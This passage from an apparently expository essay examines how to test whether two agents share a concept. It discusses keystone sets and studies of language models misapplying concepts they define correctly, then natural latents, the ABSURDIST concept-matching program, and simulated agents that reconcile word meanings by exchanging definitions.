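| Nothing is a haiku | no | no | no |

Both human mistakes lead to accepting the 5-8-5 poem, so any person who rejects it must have the correct interpretation. That one poem is therefore a keystone set. But a model that checks only for a total of 17 syllables would also reject it, and so would a model that rejects every poem. To catch all four mistakes, an examiner could use the 5-7-5 poem and the 7-5-5 poem instead.

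Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone sets are a valid test for language models if the interpretations open to models are the same as those open to people. This condition is stricter than it needs to be. The test also works if models can make only some of the mistakes people make, and a mistake no person would make is harmless if it leads to a wrong answer on some item in the set. The test fails when a model has the wrong interpretation but still gets every item right, which the researchers call potemkin understanding.

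### Correct definitions and wrong answers

To look for such cases, the researchers used a definition as the keystone, assuming that a person who can define a haiku has clearly understood what one is. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly defined a haiku as having lines of five, seven and five syllables. But when it had to complete a first line that read "___ man", it filled the blank with "Old", which gave the line two syllables instead of five. It also explained correctly that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. But when asked for a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it answered 4, although 2 and 4 add up to less than 7.

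The experiment covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme; nine ideas from game theory, such as Nash equilibrium; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models each defined every concept, and 94.2% of the 224 definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could also classify examples of the concept, generate an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it fell under the concept or no longer did.

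The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classifying rate is the highest only because the researchers doubled it. Random yes-or-no guesses are wrong about half the time, so doubling makes a score of 1 equivalent to guessing. Models got about 27.5% of the classifying answers wrong, and they failed 40% of the time when generating or editing, where the rates weren't doubled.

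All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and far more capable ones have since replaced them, so the rates are no guide to what current models can do. Whether people and models make the same kinds of mistakes still matters, because it affects how to interpret any exam score.

### Do models accept their own examples?

A model that defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it may have a consistent but mistaken interpretation, or no consistent interpretation. To distinguish the two, the researchers had nine models produce five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own text and asked whether the text was an example of the concept.

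The models gave contradictory answers about 11% of the time. The paper doubles this rate too, so it reports 0.22. GPT-4o's answers were contradictory in about 32% of cases, and those of OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, in fewer than 2%. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers were consistent no more often than expected by chance.

Inconsistent answers are a problem for the framework as well as for the models, because an interpretation gives each text a single verdict. If a model offers "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme and then denies that they are one, no single interpretation describes what it does. A keystone set can't show that such a model has the correct interpretation, because the model may judge the same text differently in another task.

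The researchers also built an automatic version of the test. A model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote five related questions and answered them. It also wrote altered versions of its answers, trying to put a mistake in each, and then graded both the originals and the altered versions. About 31% of the time, its grade didn't match whether it had meant the answer to be correct. The researchers call this rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model may also approve a wrong answer without anyone noticing. But some of the mismatches could come from arithmetic slips or from alterations that left the answer correct, so the rate isn't clearly a lower bound on misunderstanding of the concept.

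### Is a definition a good keystone?

People can also recite definitions that they can't apply. A student may memorise the definition of a Nash equilibrium and still be unable to find one in a table of payoffs. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples of the models' mistakes that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make them, but they didn't give the tasks to a comparison group of people. Their judgement is easy to believe about a triangle with sides of 2, 4 and 7, but less so about Pareto optimality.

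If people who can define a concept often misapply it, then its definition was never a keystone for people. The framework would still hold, but the experiment would show that reciting a definition is weak evidence of understanding in anyone, not that models misunderstand concepts in ways people don't. The objection has some force, because in a survey that Hampton cites, scientists often classified examples in ways that contradicted their own definitions of "behaviour".

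The choice of keystone also limits what the experiment shows about shared instances. The experiment tested whether a correct definition predicts correct verdicts, but two agents who compare instances want to know whether some correct verdicts predict others. The researchers partly anticipated this, noting that one might not credit a student with understanding the quadratic formula until the student had applied it a few times. So they simulated larger keystone sets, which added up to four correct classifications to the definition, and counted a concept as understood if the model then got ten more questions right. Enlarging the set made only a modest difference.

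Ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard, since a model that makes random mistakes 5% of the time would meet it only about 60% of the time. The study also had only ten classification examples for each literary or game-theory concept, so the simulation couldn't have used fourteen different ones. It varied the number of examples but not how well they separated one misunderstanding from another. For example, one poem with lines of seven, five and five syllables may be more likely to reveal a mistake than four ordinary haikus.

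Some of the answers that the researchers counted as correct are open to dispute. For the psychological biases, they took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority's answer counted as correct even if the vote was two to one. A model's answer may have been defensible even when it differed from the majority's.

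But disputed labels can't explain all the errors, because the models also made mistakes in game theory, where the right answer usually follows from the payoffs. Averaged over the seven models, about 21% of classifications were wrong for game theory, compared with 27% for literary techniques and 35% for biases. The gap between biases and game theory was widest for DeepSeek-R1, another model that reasons before it answers, which was wrong about 41% of the time on biases and 9% on game theory.

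The generation task has a different weakness. It often tested more than understanding of the concept. A model might have to construct a game with exactly three Pareto-optimal outcomes, or a story that showed two biases but not a third. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every generation task in game theory, yet it classified about 82% of the game-theory examples correctly. It probably had a fair idea of the concepts but couldn't construct games that met set requirements.

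### Later tests of self-agreement

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended the method of checking a model against itself to ten models and 491 concepts. The models identified these concepts in questions about medicine, finance and other subjects. Most of the models were newer, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they accepted their own examples 94% of the time and recognised their own deliberate non-examples 83% of the time. When a model had listed several examples, it accepted the whole list 80% of the time.

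These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones, because the concepts and instructions were different. Both studies tested GPT-4o. It contradicted itself in about a third of cases in the first, but came close to perfect agreement on several tests in the second. The results therefore depend a lot on how the researcher sets up the test.

The wording of the questions may explain some of the remaining contradictions. To check a non-example, the researchers asked whether the text was "an invalid example" of the concept, so a model had to answer yes to agree with itself. Mistral Large answered yes only 28% of the time, perhaps because it misinterpreted the question. A model that tends to answer yes, however, will seem consistent whether or not it understands the concept. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that more work is needed to separate this tendency from real consistency.

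Even a truly consistent model can be wrong. A model that always applies a pattern of five, eight and five syllables to haiku will mark all its own haiku correct, although the standard pattern is five, seven and five. Mancoridis and Hitzig found a possible medical example, using 215 clinician-confirmed mistakes in models' medical advice. More consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' scores on a medical exam. But the comparison involved at most ten models, and within any one model, greater consistency about a concept didn't predict more mistakes about it.

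### Judging definitions instead of writing them

In the keystone framework, a definition is one of the texts that an interpretation labels valid or invalid. The 2025 experiment had models write definitions, but one can also show them definitions and ask which are correct. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) did this with 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software engineering. They made a false version of each definition by deleting a phrase or replacing words with related ones. For example, the standard defines a hyperparameter as a "variable used to define the structure of a neural network" and how the network learns. For the false version, they cut "of a neural network".

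| Model | Correct definitions accepted | False definitions rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 75% | 63% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 94% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33% | 96% | 65% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 33% | 90% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 92% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16% | 96% | 56% |

GPT-5.2 without reasoning rejected 96% of the false definitions, but it also rejected 84% of the correct ones. Its average is only a little better than the 50% that a model would get by rejecting everything. In this it resembles the imaginary model that classifies nothing as a haiku. It would have looked like an expert on a test that contained only false definitions, so a test also needs items on which the right answer is yes.

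The low scores may not mean that the models misunderstood the terms. The prompt printed in the paper includes the definition but not the term it defines. If that is all the models saw, they had to guess what "variable used to define the structure of a neural network" was meant to define, and could reasonably have rejected it. The researchers also used only one prompt. In a sample of the correct definitions that GPT-5.2 had rejected with reasoning switched on, they found its criticism accurate but too strict in 62% of cases.

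Accepting a false definition can also be a sign of knowledge. The standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inactive "until a failure occurs in a primary element". Ejaz and colleagues removed "in a primary element", and GPT-5.2 accepted the altered definition but put the missing idea back in its explanation, without mentioning the omission. A human expert reading quickly might well do the same.

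### Right once and right every time

More recent models do very well on simple questions, but they don't answer all of them correctly every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on tasks that most people find easy. One task was to look at the coffee mugs at the front of a picture and count those with no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants.

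The best five models got 96% to 98% of the answers right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each of the four questions in a family four times. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%.

If a model's mistakes were scattered at random, 97% accuracy on single answers would produce 16 correct answers in a row only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because mistakes cluster on particular questions, which a model may get wrong on every try. Mistakes cluster much less within families, so a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely than usual to fail its variants. Among the top 12 models, most families with any mistake had mistakes on just one of the four questions.

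This pattern can make keystone sets less reliable for models than for people. If a person thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, almost any haiku will reveal the mistake. A model that is right about three versions of a question and wrong about the fourth is more like the agent that accepts every pigeon except one, so testing it on a few typical cases will probably miss the exception.

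Different models often failed the same question. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 to that variant, but only 11 to the other three questions combined. So when two models certify a term by comparing verdicts, their agreement may include shared mistakes that a person would notice at once.

The exam also gives some evidence that different tasks are hard for people and for models. Before the final selection of questions, people did worst on mathematical and algorithmic tasks (76% correct) and best on visual ones (84%). The order was reversed for models, which got 98% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks and 83% on visual ones. Across 19 narrower categories, people's and models' accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. An exam that concentrates on tasks people often get wrong, such as logical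 deduction, would therefore include few questions of the kinds models most often get wrong, such as counting objects in a picture.

That comparison is limited because people and models answered different sets of questions, and the researchers had chosen questions that some earlier model got wrong. People have not met the stricter standard. On the original questions in the final exam, a single person was right 90.8% of the time without a calculator or other tools, and the researchers didn't test people on the variants or on repeated tries.

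Most of the models' mistakes also had little to do with concepts. About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. A model that miscounts mugs behind one another may have the concept of a mug but fail to detect one of them. A wrong verdict can come from a wrong belief about the object, as with the two people who disagreed about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer. Another 8% came from mistaking a question for a familiar one, such as by giving the usual answer to a riddle with a crucial detail changed. These errors are closer to misunderstandings, though of the question more than of any one concept.

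### How many instances are enough?

How many instances of agreement an examiner needs depends on which misunderstandings the agent being tested could have. The same correct answers can therefore be strong evidence that a person has a concept but weak evidence that a model does.

Examiners have learned from years of teaching what mistakes people tend to make. They can learn what mistakes models make by collecting examples, as Kelly and colleagues did, starting with ones that users had posted on social media. This knowledge goes out of date as developers release new models, but not immediately. Sixteen of the 18 models in the study came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, and the questions still exposed mistakes in all of them.

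An examiner who doesn't know which mistakes are possible can use a random sample instead of a keystone set. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that a model that gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right should get about 95% of other questions from the same source right, however strange its interpretation is. A keystone set has only one or two poems, but by the rule of three, a model would have to get about 300 randomly drawn poems right without a mistake to bring the upper limit on its error rate down to 1%. That limit wouldn't cover poems written to trick the model.

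## What besides agreement on instances would show that concepts coincide?

Showing that two agents rarely disagree can take hundreds of random instances. Other evidence may reveal more about whether their concepts coincide, from fewer instances. An observer can study how the parts of what the agents observe depend on one another, how each agent's concepts relate to its other concepts, or what definitions the agents give. Like Carnap's questions about possible cases, all of these can provide evidence about objects that neither agent has judged.

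### Explaining the same observations

Agents often explain what they observe by positing something they can't observe. A doctor who keeps seeing fever and rash together may posit an infection. Such a quantity is called a latent variable, or latent. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure of working out the value of its latent from another agent's, even if the two explain the world quite differently.

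Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two quantities, X₁ and X₂, and give the same probability to every combination of values, including combinations that have never come up. This is stronger agreement than giving the same verdicts so far, but the latent variables behind their predictions may still be completely different.

A latent *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given the latent, so someone who knows its value learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁. A latent is *redundant* if X₁ alone determines it and so does X₂ alone. A *natural* latent meets both conditions. One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. A measurement at either end of the container gives nearly the same temperature. Given the temperature, the movements of the molecules at one end carry almost no information about those at the other.

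The translation theorem applies when both agents' latents mediate. Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is also redundant. If her latent is a function of his, anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers.

Redundancy is enough because X₁ and X₂ are independent once Bob's latent is fixed, so any information they share must be in his latent. If X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent, then her latent consists of information they share, and Bob's latent contains it. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, which mediates trivially because X₁ has no uncertainty left once its value is fixed. He could also use X₂. Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each determine her latent.

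### Two bits

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits. Alice's latent is the first bit and Bob's is the second. Both agents make perfect predictions and both latents mediate, but neither latent carries any information about the other. The theorem gives no guarantee here because neither latent is redundant. The only natural latent for these bits is a constant, because the bits share no information.

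Now suppose the two bits are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. Take any latent that mediates, and let *q* be the probability that the first bit is 1 when the latent has some particular value. The second bit always equals the first, so it has the same probability of being 1. Since the bits are independent given the latent, the probability that the first is 1 and the second is 0 is *q*(1 − *q*). That combination never happens, so *q* must be 0 or 1. Every value of the latent therefore determines both bits.

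Bob's latent may contain more than Alice's. If he tosses a coin and includes the result in his latent, his latent still determines hers, but hers no longer determines his. When both latents are natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in how the agents label the values.

Between these extremes, the bits match most of the time. If Alice's latent is still the first bit and Bob's is the second, the table shows how much uncertainty about her latent remains for someone who knows his. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

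| How often the two bits match | Uncertainty left about Alice's latent |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 75% | 0.81 bits |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits |

No other latent that mediates between these bits could leave Alice worse off. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly, though not all at once, as the bits match less often. When they match nine times out of ten, Bob's latent may leave almost half of the original uncertainty.

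In general, the uncertainty left about Alice's latent is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Carol tosses it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails was more common, then tosses it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, and leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The bias mediates perfectly between the batches, so by the theorem it determines the first majority to within about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately halves this limit, because the first batch determines its own majority exactly. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

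Whether a variable is natural also depends on how one divides the observations. A single roll of a die gives very little evidence about whether the die is biased, so the bias is far from redundant over individual rolls. But 500 rolls give a good estimate of the bias, and another 500 give nearly the same estimate, so the bias is approximately natural over the two halves of 1,000 rolls.

### What the theorem needs

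In the park, let X₁ be an animal's head and X₂ its feet. Agent A, who judges by feathers, could nearly always tell from either one whether the animal has feathers, so A's latent is close to redundant. But it doesn't mediate between them, because even among animals with feathers, a duck's bill is a strong sign of webbed feet. Something more like the animal's species comes closer.

B's latent, whether the animal flies, doesn't mediate either, because among flying animals a beak is still a sign of a bird's feet and a furry muzzle is a sign of a bat's. If B can fully explain which heads go with which feet, it must be using another latent as well. The two latents together will contain nearly all the information needed to pick out the animals with feathers, because the argument for the theorem works as long as A's latent is redundant and B's mediates.

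So B's model of the world could contain A's concept even though B's term means something else. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't provide it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide what they observe into the same X₁ and X₂. Quine's linguist couldn't assume this, since a speaker might divide a scene into parts of rabbits where the linguist sees whole ones. A useful natural latent also doesn't always exist. An exact one requires some fact that can be determined from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, and that accounts for all the statistical dependence between them.

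Small differences between the agents' predictions can matter much more than small errors in mediation or redundancy. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* reports that two agents' predictions can be almost the same while their natural latents contain very different information. This can happen when a rare event has many possible outcomes. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two radio receivers that are nearly always silent but occasionally both pick up the same message, a random string of a million bits. Bob expects a message on one day in a thousand, and Alice on one day in a billion. By the usual measure, their predictions differ by less than 0.02 bits a day. Alice hardly needs a latent, while Bob's latent is the message, which contains about 1,000 bits a day on average.

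There has been progress on finding natural latents in data. A looser version, the stochastic natural latent, requires only that each of three variables (the latent, X₁ and X₂) mediates between the other two. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* points out that such triples are relatively easy to test for. It also tried to prove that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one, the stricter kind that the translation theorem uses. A step in that proof was invalid, but a new proof, *Redux*, followed in August 2026.

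### Friendship and chairs

Work on natural latents tends to use the same few examples, such as gases, coins, dogs and trees. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes this work for rarely dealing with concepts as abstract as friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, and proposes a more varied list of concepts that includes monogamy and consciousness.

Redundancy is hard to establish for friendship. Either half of a container of gas reveals the temperature, but it isn't clear which two pieces of evidence would each reveal a friendship. Two people who have lunch together every day may just work in the same office, and two close friends may not have written to each other for a year. A longer record of how two people treat each other might be enough, just as 500 rolls of a die are, but nobody has shown this.

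A commenter on the post doubted that "chair" is a natural abstraction, since rocking chairs, office chairs and airplane seats look very different and have in common mainly that one person can sit on them. The same doubt would apply to many everyday words for tools and furniture.

Another commenter gave the example of honesty. People usually think it dishonest to wave a white flag and then attack, but are less sure about an ambush in war, although both deceive the enemy. One explanation in the discussion was that "dishonest" partly expresses disapproval. If so, Alice and Bob could agree exactly about what soldiers will do and what will follow, but disagree about which of them are dishonest. No theorem that starts from agreement in predictions about the soldiers could rule this out.

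Wentworth and Lorell are more optimistic about concepts in general. They point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies have already narrowed down what a word could refer to, and that researchers find what appear to be human concepts inside neural networks. These observations are good evidence that different minds often arrive at similar concepts, but weaker evidence that they arrive at the same ones, because Marti and colleagues found many variants of the concepts behind ordinary nouns.

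### Matching concepts by their neighbours

Even without comparing predictions, an observer can compare how each agent's concepts relate to one another. An English speaker who has never heard German could say how similar cats, dogs, lions, sharks and tortoises are to one another. A German speaker could do the same for *Katze*, *Hund*, *Löwe*, *Hai* and *Schildkröte*. If "cat" relates to the other English words roughly as *Katze* relates to the other German ones, the two words probably correspond.

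In *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) present a program called ABSURDIST that finds correspondences in this way. They wanted to answer Fodor's objection that similarity between two people's concepts presupposes identity, because one has to identify the features that the concepts share. ABSURDIST takes two tables as input, one for each person, showing how dissimilar that person's concepts are to one another, so it doesn't need any shared features.

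The program keeps a score between 0 and 1 for every possible pair of concepts, one from each system, and starts all the scores at about 0.5. It then adjusts them thousands of times. A pair's score rises if related pairs support it and falls if rival pairs compete with it. With no outside information, the net effect on a pair is:

net effect = 0.4 × support − 0.6 × competition

For a concept *q* in the first system and *x* in the second, the support is a sum over every other pair (*r*, *y*):

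support = Σ e^(−|*D*(*q*, *r*) − *D*(*x*, *y*)|) × score(*r*, *y*) / (*n* − 1)

Here *D* is the dissimilarity between two concepts in the same system, and *n* is the number of concepts in the smaller system. A pair (*r*, *y*) strongly supports matching *q* with *x* if *r* is about as far from *q* as *y* is from *x*, and if *r* and *y* also seem to correspond. The competition is the average score of the rival pairs, which match *q* with something other than *x* or *x* with something other than *q*.

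Suppose each system has three animals. In both languages, the dissimilarity is 2 between cat and lion, 7 between lion and shark, and 9 between cat and shark. If all the scores start at 0.5, the support for matching "cat" with *Katze* is 0.50, and the support for matching it with *Löwe* or *Hai* is 0.29. The competition is 0.5 in every case, so after one round the score for "cat" and *Katze* falls to 0.45, and the scores for the two wrong pairs fall to about 0.41. As the scores for the wrong pairs keep falling, the competition decreases, and after a few more rounds the scores for the correct pairs begin to rise towards 1.

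The program uses e^(−|difference|) to compare one person's numbers directly with another's, so both people have to use the same scale. If one rated dissimilarity from 1 to 7 and the other from 0 to 100, somebody would have to convert the ratings first.

### How well the program does

Goldstone and Rogosky tested ABSURDIST on made-up concepts, which they represented as random points on a plane, with coordinates from 0 to 1,000. They made a second system by copying the points and moving each copy slightly.

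Larger systems were easier to match, provided the copies were accurate enough. A concept in a larger system has more neighbours, and its distances to them help to identify it. With 0.3% noise, the program found every correspondence less than half the time for systems of three concepts, but 74% of the time for five and 92% for fifteen. With 0.6% noise, it matched all fifteen only 17% of the time, which is still far better than random guessing, which would succeed less than once in a trillion attempts.

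The program usually found either all the correspondences or none, because each correct pair supports the others. It also worked when one person lacked a concept that the other had. In one test, three points in each system had counterparts in the other and the fourth didn't, as if both people knew about mushrooms, fungi and spores, but only one knew about truffles and only the other about morels. The program matched the first three points and left the fourth in each system unmatched.

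The noise in these tests was very low compared with the noise in human ratings. If 0.3% means three units on the scale of 1,000, the original and copied coordinates would correlate almost perfectly, whereas Sicilian students' ratings on two occasions correlated at only about 0.6. The simulations show that within-system similarities can be enough to match concepts, but they don't show that the similarities in real people's concepts are usually enough.

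A later version of the program can use labelled, directed relations, such as "cats eat fish", as well as general similarity. Feng, Goldstone and Menkov (2004), in *A Graph Matching Algorithm and Its Application to Conceptual System Translation*, tested it on random networks. It always found the correct mapping when the two networks were identical. Adding and deleting a given percentage of the links impaired matching much more than changing the strength of every link by up to that percentage. When links were added and deleted, larger networks were harder to match than smaller ones.

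### Hot and cold

Matching by relations fails when a system is symmetrical. Suppose the words "cold", "cool", "warm" and "hot" are evenly spaced, and so are the German words *kalt*, *kühl*, *warm* and *heiß*. The correct mapping preserves every distance, but so does the reverse mapping, which pairs "cold" with *heiß* and "cool" with the German *warm*. The two tables of dissimilarities therefore give no basis for choosing between them. ABSURDIST's starting scores vary slightly at random, and on a scale like this that variation would determine which mapping it found.

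The later version starts every score at 0.5 and breaks ties at random at the end. On a symmetrical scale, it could even match "cold" with *heiß* and "cool" with *kühl*, which doesn't preserve the distances. Feng and colleagues used only networks without symmetry in their basic tests, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

Two concepts can have the same set of distances to their neighbours without the system being symmetrical. Goldstone and Rogosky tried five points, two of which were each at distances of 187, 278, 333 and 400 from the other four. ABSURDIST still told the two apart every time, because the points at those distances were different for each, and the program could identify those points from their own distances. It fails only when an entire system can be rearranged without changing any distance.

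Shared instances can break the symmetry. If both speakers touch the same ice cube, and one says "cold" and the other says *kalt*, that rules out the reversed mapping and so fixes the other three words. A more symmetrical system needs more instances. For example, if three concepts are all equally dissimilar, there are six possible mappings. Matching one pair leaves two, and matching a second pair leaves one.

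Outside evidence also helps when there is no symmetry. With fifteen concepts and 0.6% noise, ABSURDIST found 31% of the correspondences on its own. Goldstone and Rogosky then gave one correct pair a starting score of 1. If this had helped only that pair, the figure would have risen to at most 35.6%, but it rose much further because the known pair helped identify its neighbours. Feng and colleagues found the same effect, and each further pair brought a smaller gain.

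Adding relations with a direction, such as "is colder than", could also distinguish "cold" from "hot". But the observer would have to know which German relation corresponded to each English one. If the observer took the German for "is hotter than" to mean "is colder than", the program would reverse the temperature scale with high confidence.

Even a perfect match doesn't show that the concepts refer to the same things. Goldstone and Rogosky mention Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a twin earth where the liquid called "water" looks and behaves like ours but isn't H₂O. The inhabitants' concepts would be related to one another just as ours are, so ABSURDIST would match their "water" with ours, even though the two words refer to different substances.

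### Armchairs and recliners

Agents that share enough language can exchange definitions. Adrian and Plaza, in *Agent-based agreement over concept meaning using contrast sets*, built pairs of simulated agents that do this whenever they disagree about an object. The agents represent each concept by a word, a definition and a set of known examples. An agent's concepts form a *contrast set*, meaning every object in its domain falls under exactly one of them.

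The idea of a contrast set comes from studies of how people use words. A customer who asks a furniture shop for "one armchair and four chairs" uses "chair" to mean chairs without arms, even if they would normally agree that an armchair is a chair. A seller who brought three armchairs and two ordinary chairs would have misunderstood the order, even though two of the armchairs would count as chairs in the usual sense.

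In the simplest case, the two agents classify seats in the same way but have different words for one kind. Both use "stool" for a seat with no arms and no back, and "chair" for one with a back but no arms. For a seat with both, Agent 1 says "armchair" and Agent 2 says "recliner", and neither has the other's word.

Suppose Agent 2 is the first to ask, and it asks what Agent 1 means by "armchair". Agent 1 replies with the part of its definition that covers the object, "with arms, with a back". Agent 2 finds that the seats among its own examples that fit this description are exactly its recliners. It concludes that the words are synonyms and starts saying "armchair". If Agent 1 had asked first, both would have ended up saying "recliner".

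The same procedure can deal with cases where two agents use one word for different concepts, though less directly. In one such case, both agents say "chair", but Agent 1 means any seat with a back and Agent 2 means any seat without arms. The table shows their definitions before and after they have seen three seats.

| Word | Agent 1 at first | Agent 2 at first | Both at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
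| Stool | no arms, no back | (no such word) | no arms, no back |
| Chair | with a back | no arms | no arms, with a back |
| Armchair | (no such word) | with arms and a back | with arms and a back |

The first seat has arms and a back. Agent 1 calls it a chair and Agent 2 calls it an armchair. Agent 1 asks for the definition of "armchair" and finds that only some of the things it calls chairs fit. It therefore treats "armchair" as a narrower term than "chair" and splits its old concept into armchairs and chairs without arms.

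The next seat has a back but no arms. Both agents call it a chair, and each accepts the other's verdict. But "chair" still means different things to them, since Agent 2 would also use it for a stool. They discover the difference only when they see a stool. Agent 2 then splits its concept of a chair in the same way.

The agents can appear to disagree about an object they classify alike because they use synonyms for it, or appear to agree because they both call it a "chair" even though their concepts differ. Exchanging definitions corrects both impressions, but these agents do so only after a disagreement. If the shop had sold only ordinary chairs, they would never have found out that they used "chair" differently.

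### Exchanging every definition

Adrian and Plaza's *An Approach to Interaction-Based Concept Convergence in Multi-Agent Systems* describes a procedure in which agents exchange all their definitions at the start, so they don't have to wait for a disagreement. Each agent applies the other's definitions to its own examples. It reports whether, among those examples, two concepts cover the same ones, one concept includes the other, they partly overlap, or they have none in common. The agents then combine their reports.

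Exchanging definitions can reveal a relation between concepts that neither agent could see alone, even without exchanging examples. Suppose Agent A has seen pigeons and penguins, and Agent B has seen pigeons and bats. A sends the definition "has feathers" and B sends "flies". Among A's examples, everything that flies has feathers, so B's concept seems narrower to A. Among B's examples, everything that has feathers flies, so A's concept seems narrower to B. Both can be right about what they have seen only if the concepts partly overlap.

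The main weakness is that agents need a shared language to state the definitions. If they disagreed about what counts as an arm, "no arms" would mislead them. Adrian and Plaza suggest that the agents could then settle the meaning of "arm" before returning to chairs. They would need further words to do that, so they would eventually have to rely on words they already share or on pointing at objects.

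A shared language can also be too limited to express a difference. In ordinary English, a recliner is a seat that tilts back, and many armchairs don't. Adrian and Plaza's agents describe seats only by their arms and backs, so they can't state this difference. Even if Agent 2's definition did include tilting back, the test for synonyms could miss the difference. Agent 2 checks only whether "with arms, with a back" picks out the same examples as its own concept, and the examples would match if every seat with arms that Agent 2 had seen happened to tilt.

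The demonstration used three short scenarios with stools, chairs and armchairs. Both agents use "chair" for ordinary chairs, but only Agent 1 also uses it for armchairs and only Agent 2 for stools, so the two meanings partly overlap. The agents could sort this out because one of them already had a separate word for each disputed kind of seat. Adrian and Plaza leave the general case of partial overlap, such as between "has feathers" and "flies", to later work. In the third scenario, one agent starts with only the word "seat" and learns the other's three words.

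These agents also have an advantage over people and language models in that the definitions they send are the rules they use. The language models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested often misapplied concepts they had defined correctly, and people often leave out features that predict their judgements. So a definition from a person or a language model is better treated as a hypothesis about how they will classify things.

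### What each kind of evidence adds

Some pairs of concepts are easy to tell apart with one kind of evidence but impossible to tell apart with another. The table's entries hold if the agents answer truthfully and make no mistakes.

| Pair of concepts | Verdicts on shared instances | Latents that explain the same observations | Relations to other concepts | Exchanged definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
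| Has feathers, flies (park by day) | No | No | If only one is close to "bat" | Yes |
| Has a heart, has a kidney (healthy vertebrates) | No | No | If only one is close to "pump" | Yes |
| Cold, hot (evenly spaced scale) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Rabbit, undetached rabbit part | No | No | Not if every relation can be reinterpreted to fit | If the agents share words such as "part" and "same" |

Latents don't separate any of these pairs, because the translation theorem is about information, and coextensive concepts carry the same information. The theorem also applies whether an agent labels a high temperature "hot" or "cold". But it can greatly reduce the number of shared instances that the agents need. If Alice's latent is a function of Bob's and Bob's has only two values, one instance of each value is enough to write the complete dictionary from Bob's values to Alice's. This reduction depends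 on the theorem's conditions, which an observer who has only the agents' verdicts can't check.

Relations between concepts also make each shared instance stronger evidence, because settling what "cold" applies to settles the rest of the temperature scale. They can show that two concepts play different roles even when they apply to the same things, as "has a heart" and "has a kidney" do. So a difference in relations doesn't show that two concepts apply to different things.

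Asking two agents for their definitions is the quickest way to find cases on which they might disagree. If A defines a bird as something with feathers and B defines it as something that flies, an observer can test them with a bat. If A says it isn't a bird and B says it is, their verdicts support the definitions they gave. If both say it isn't, B either isn't using the definition it gave or has made a mistake about the bat.
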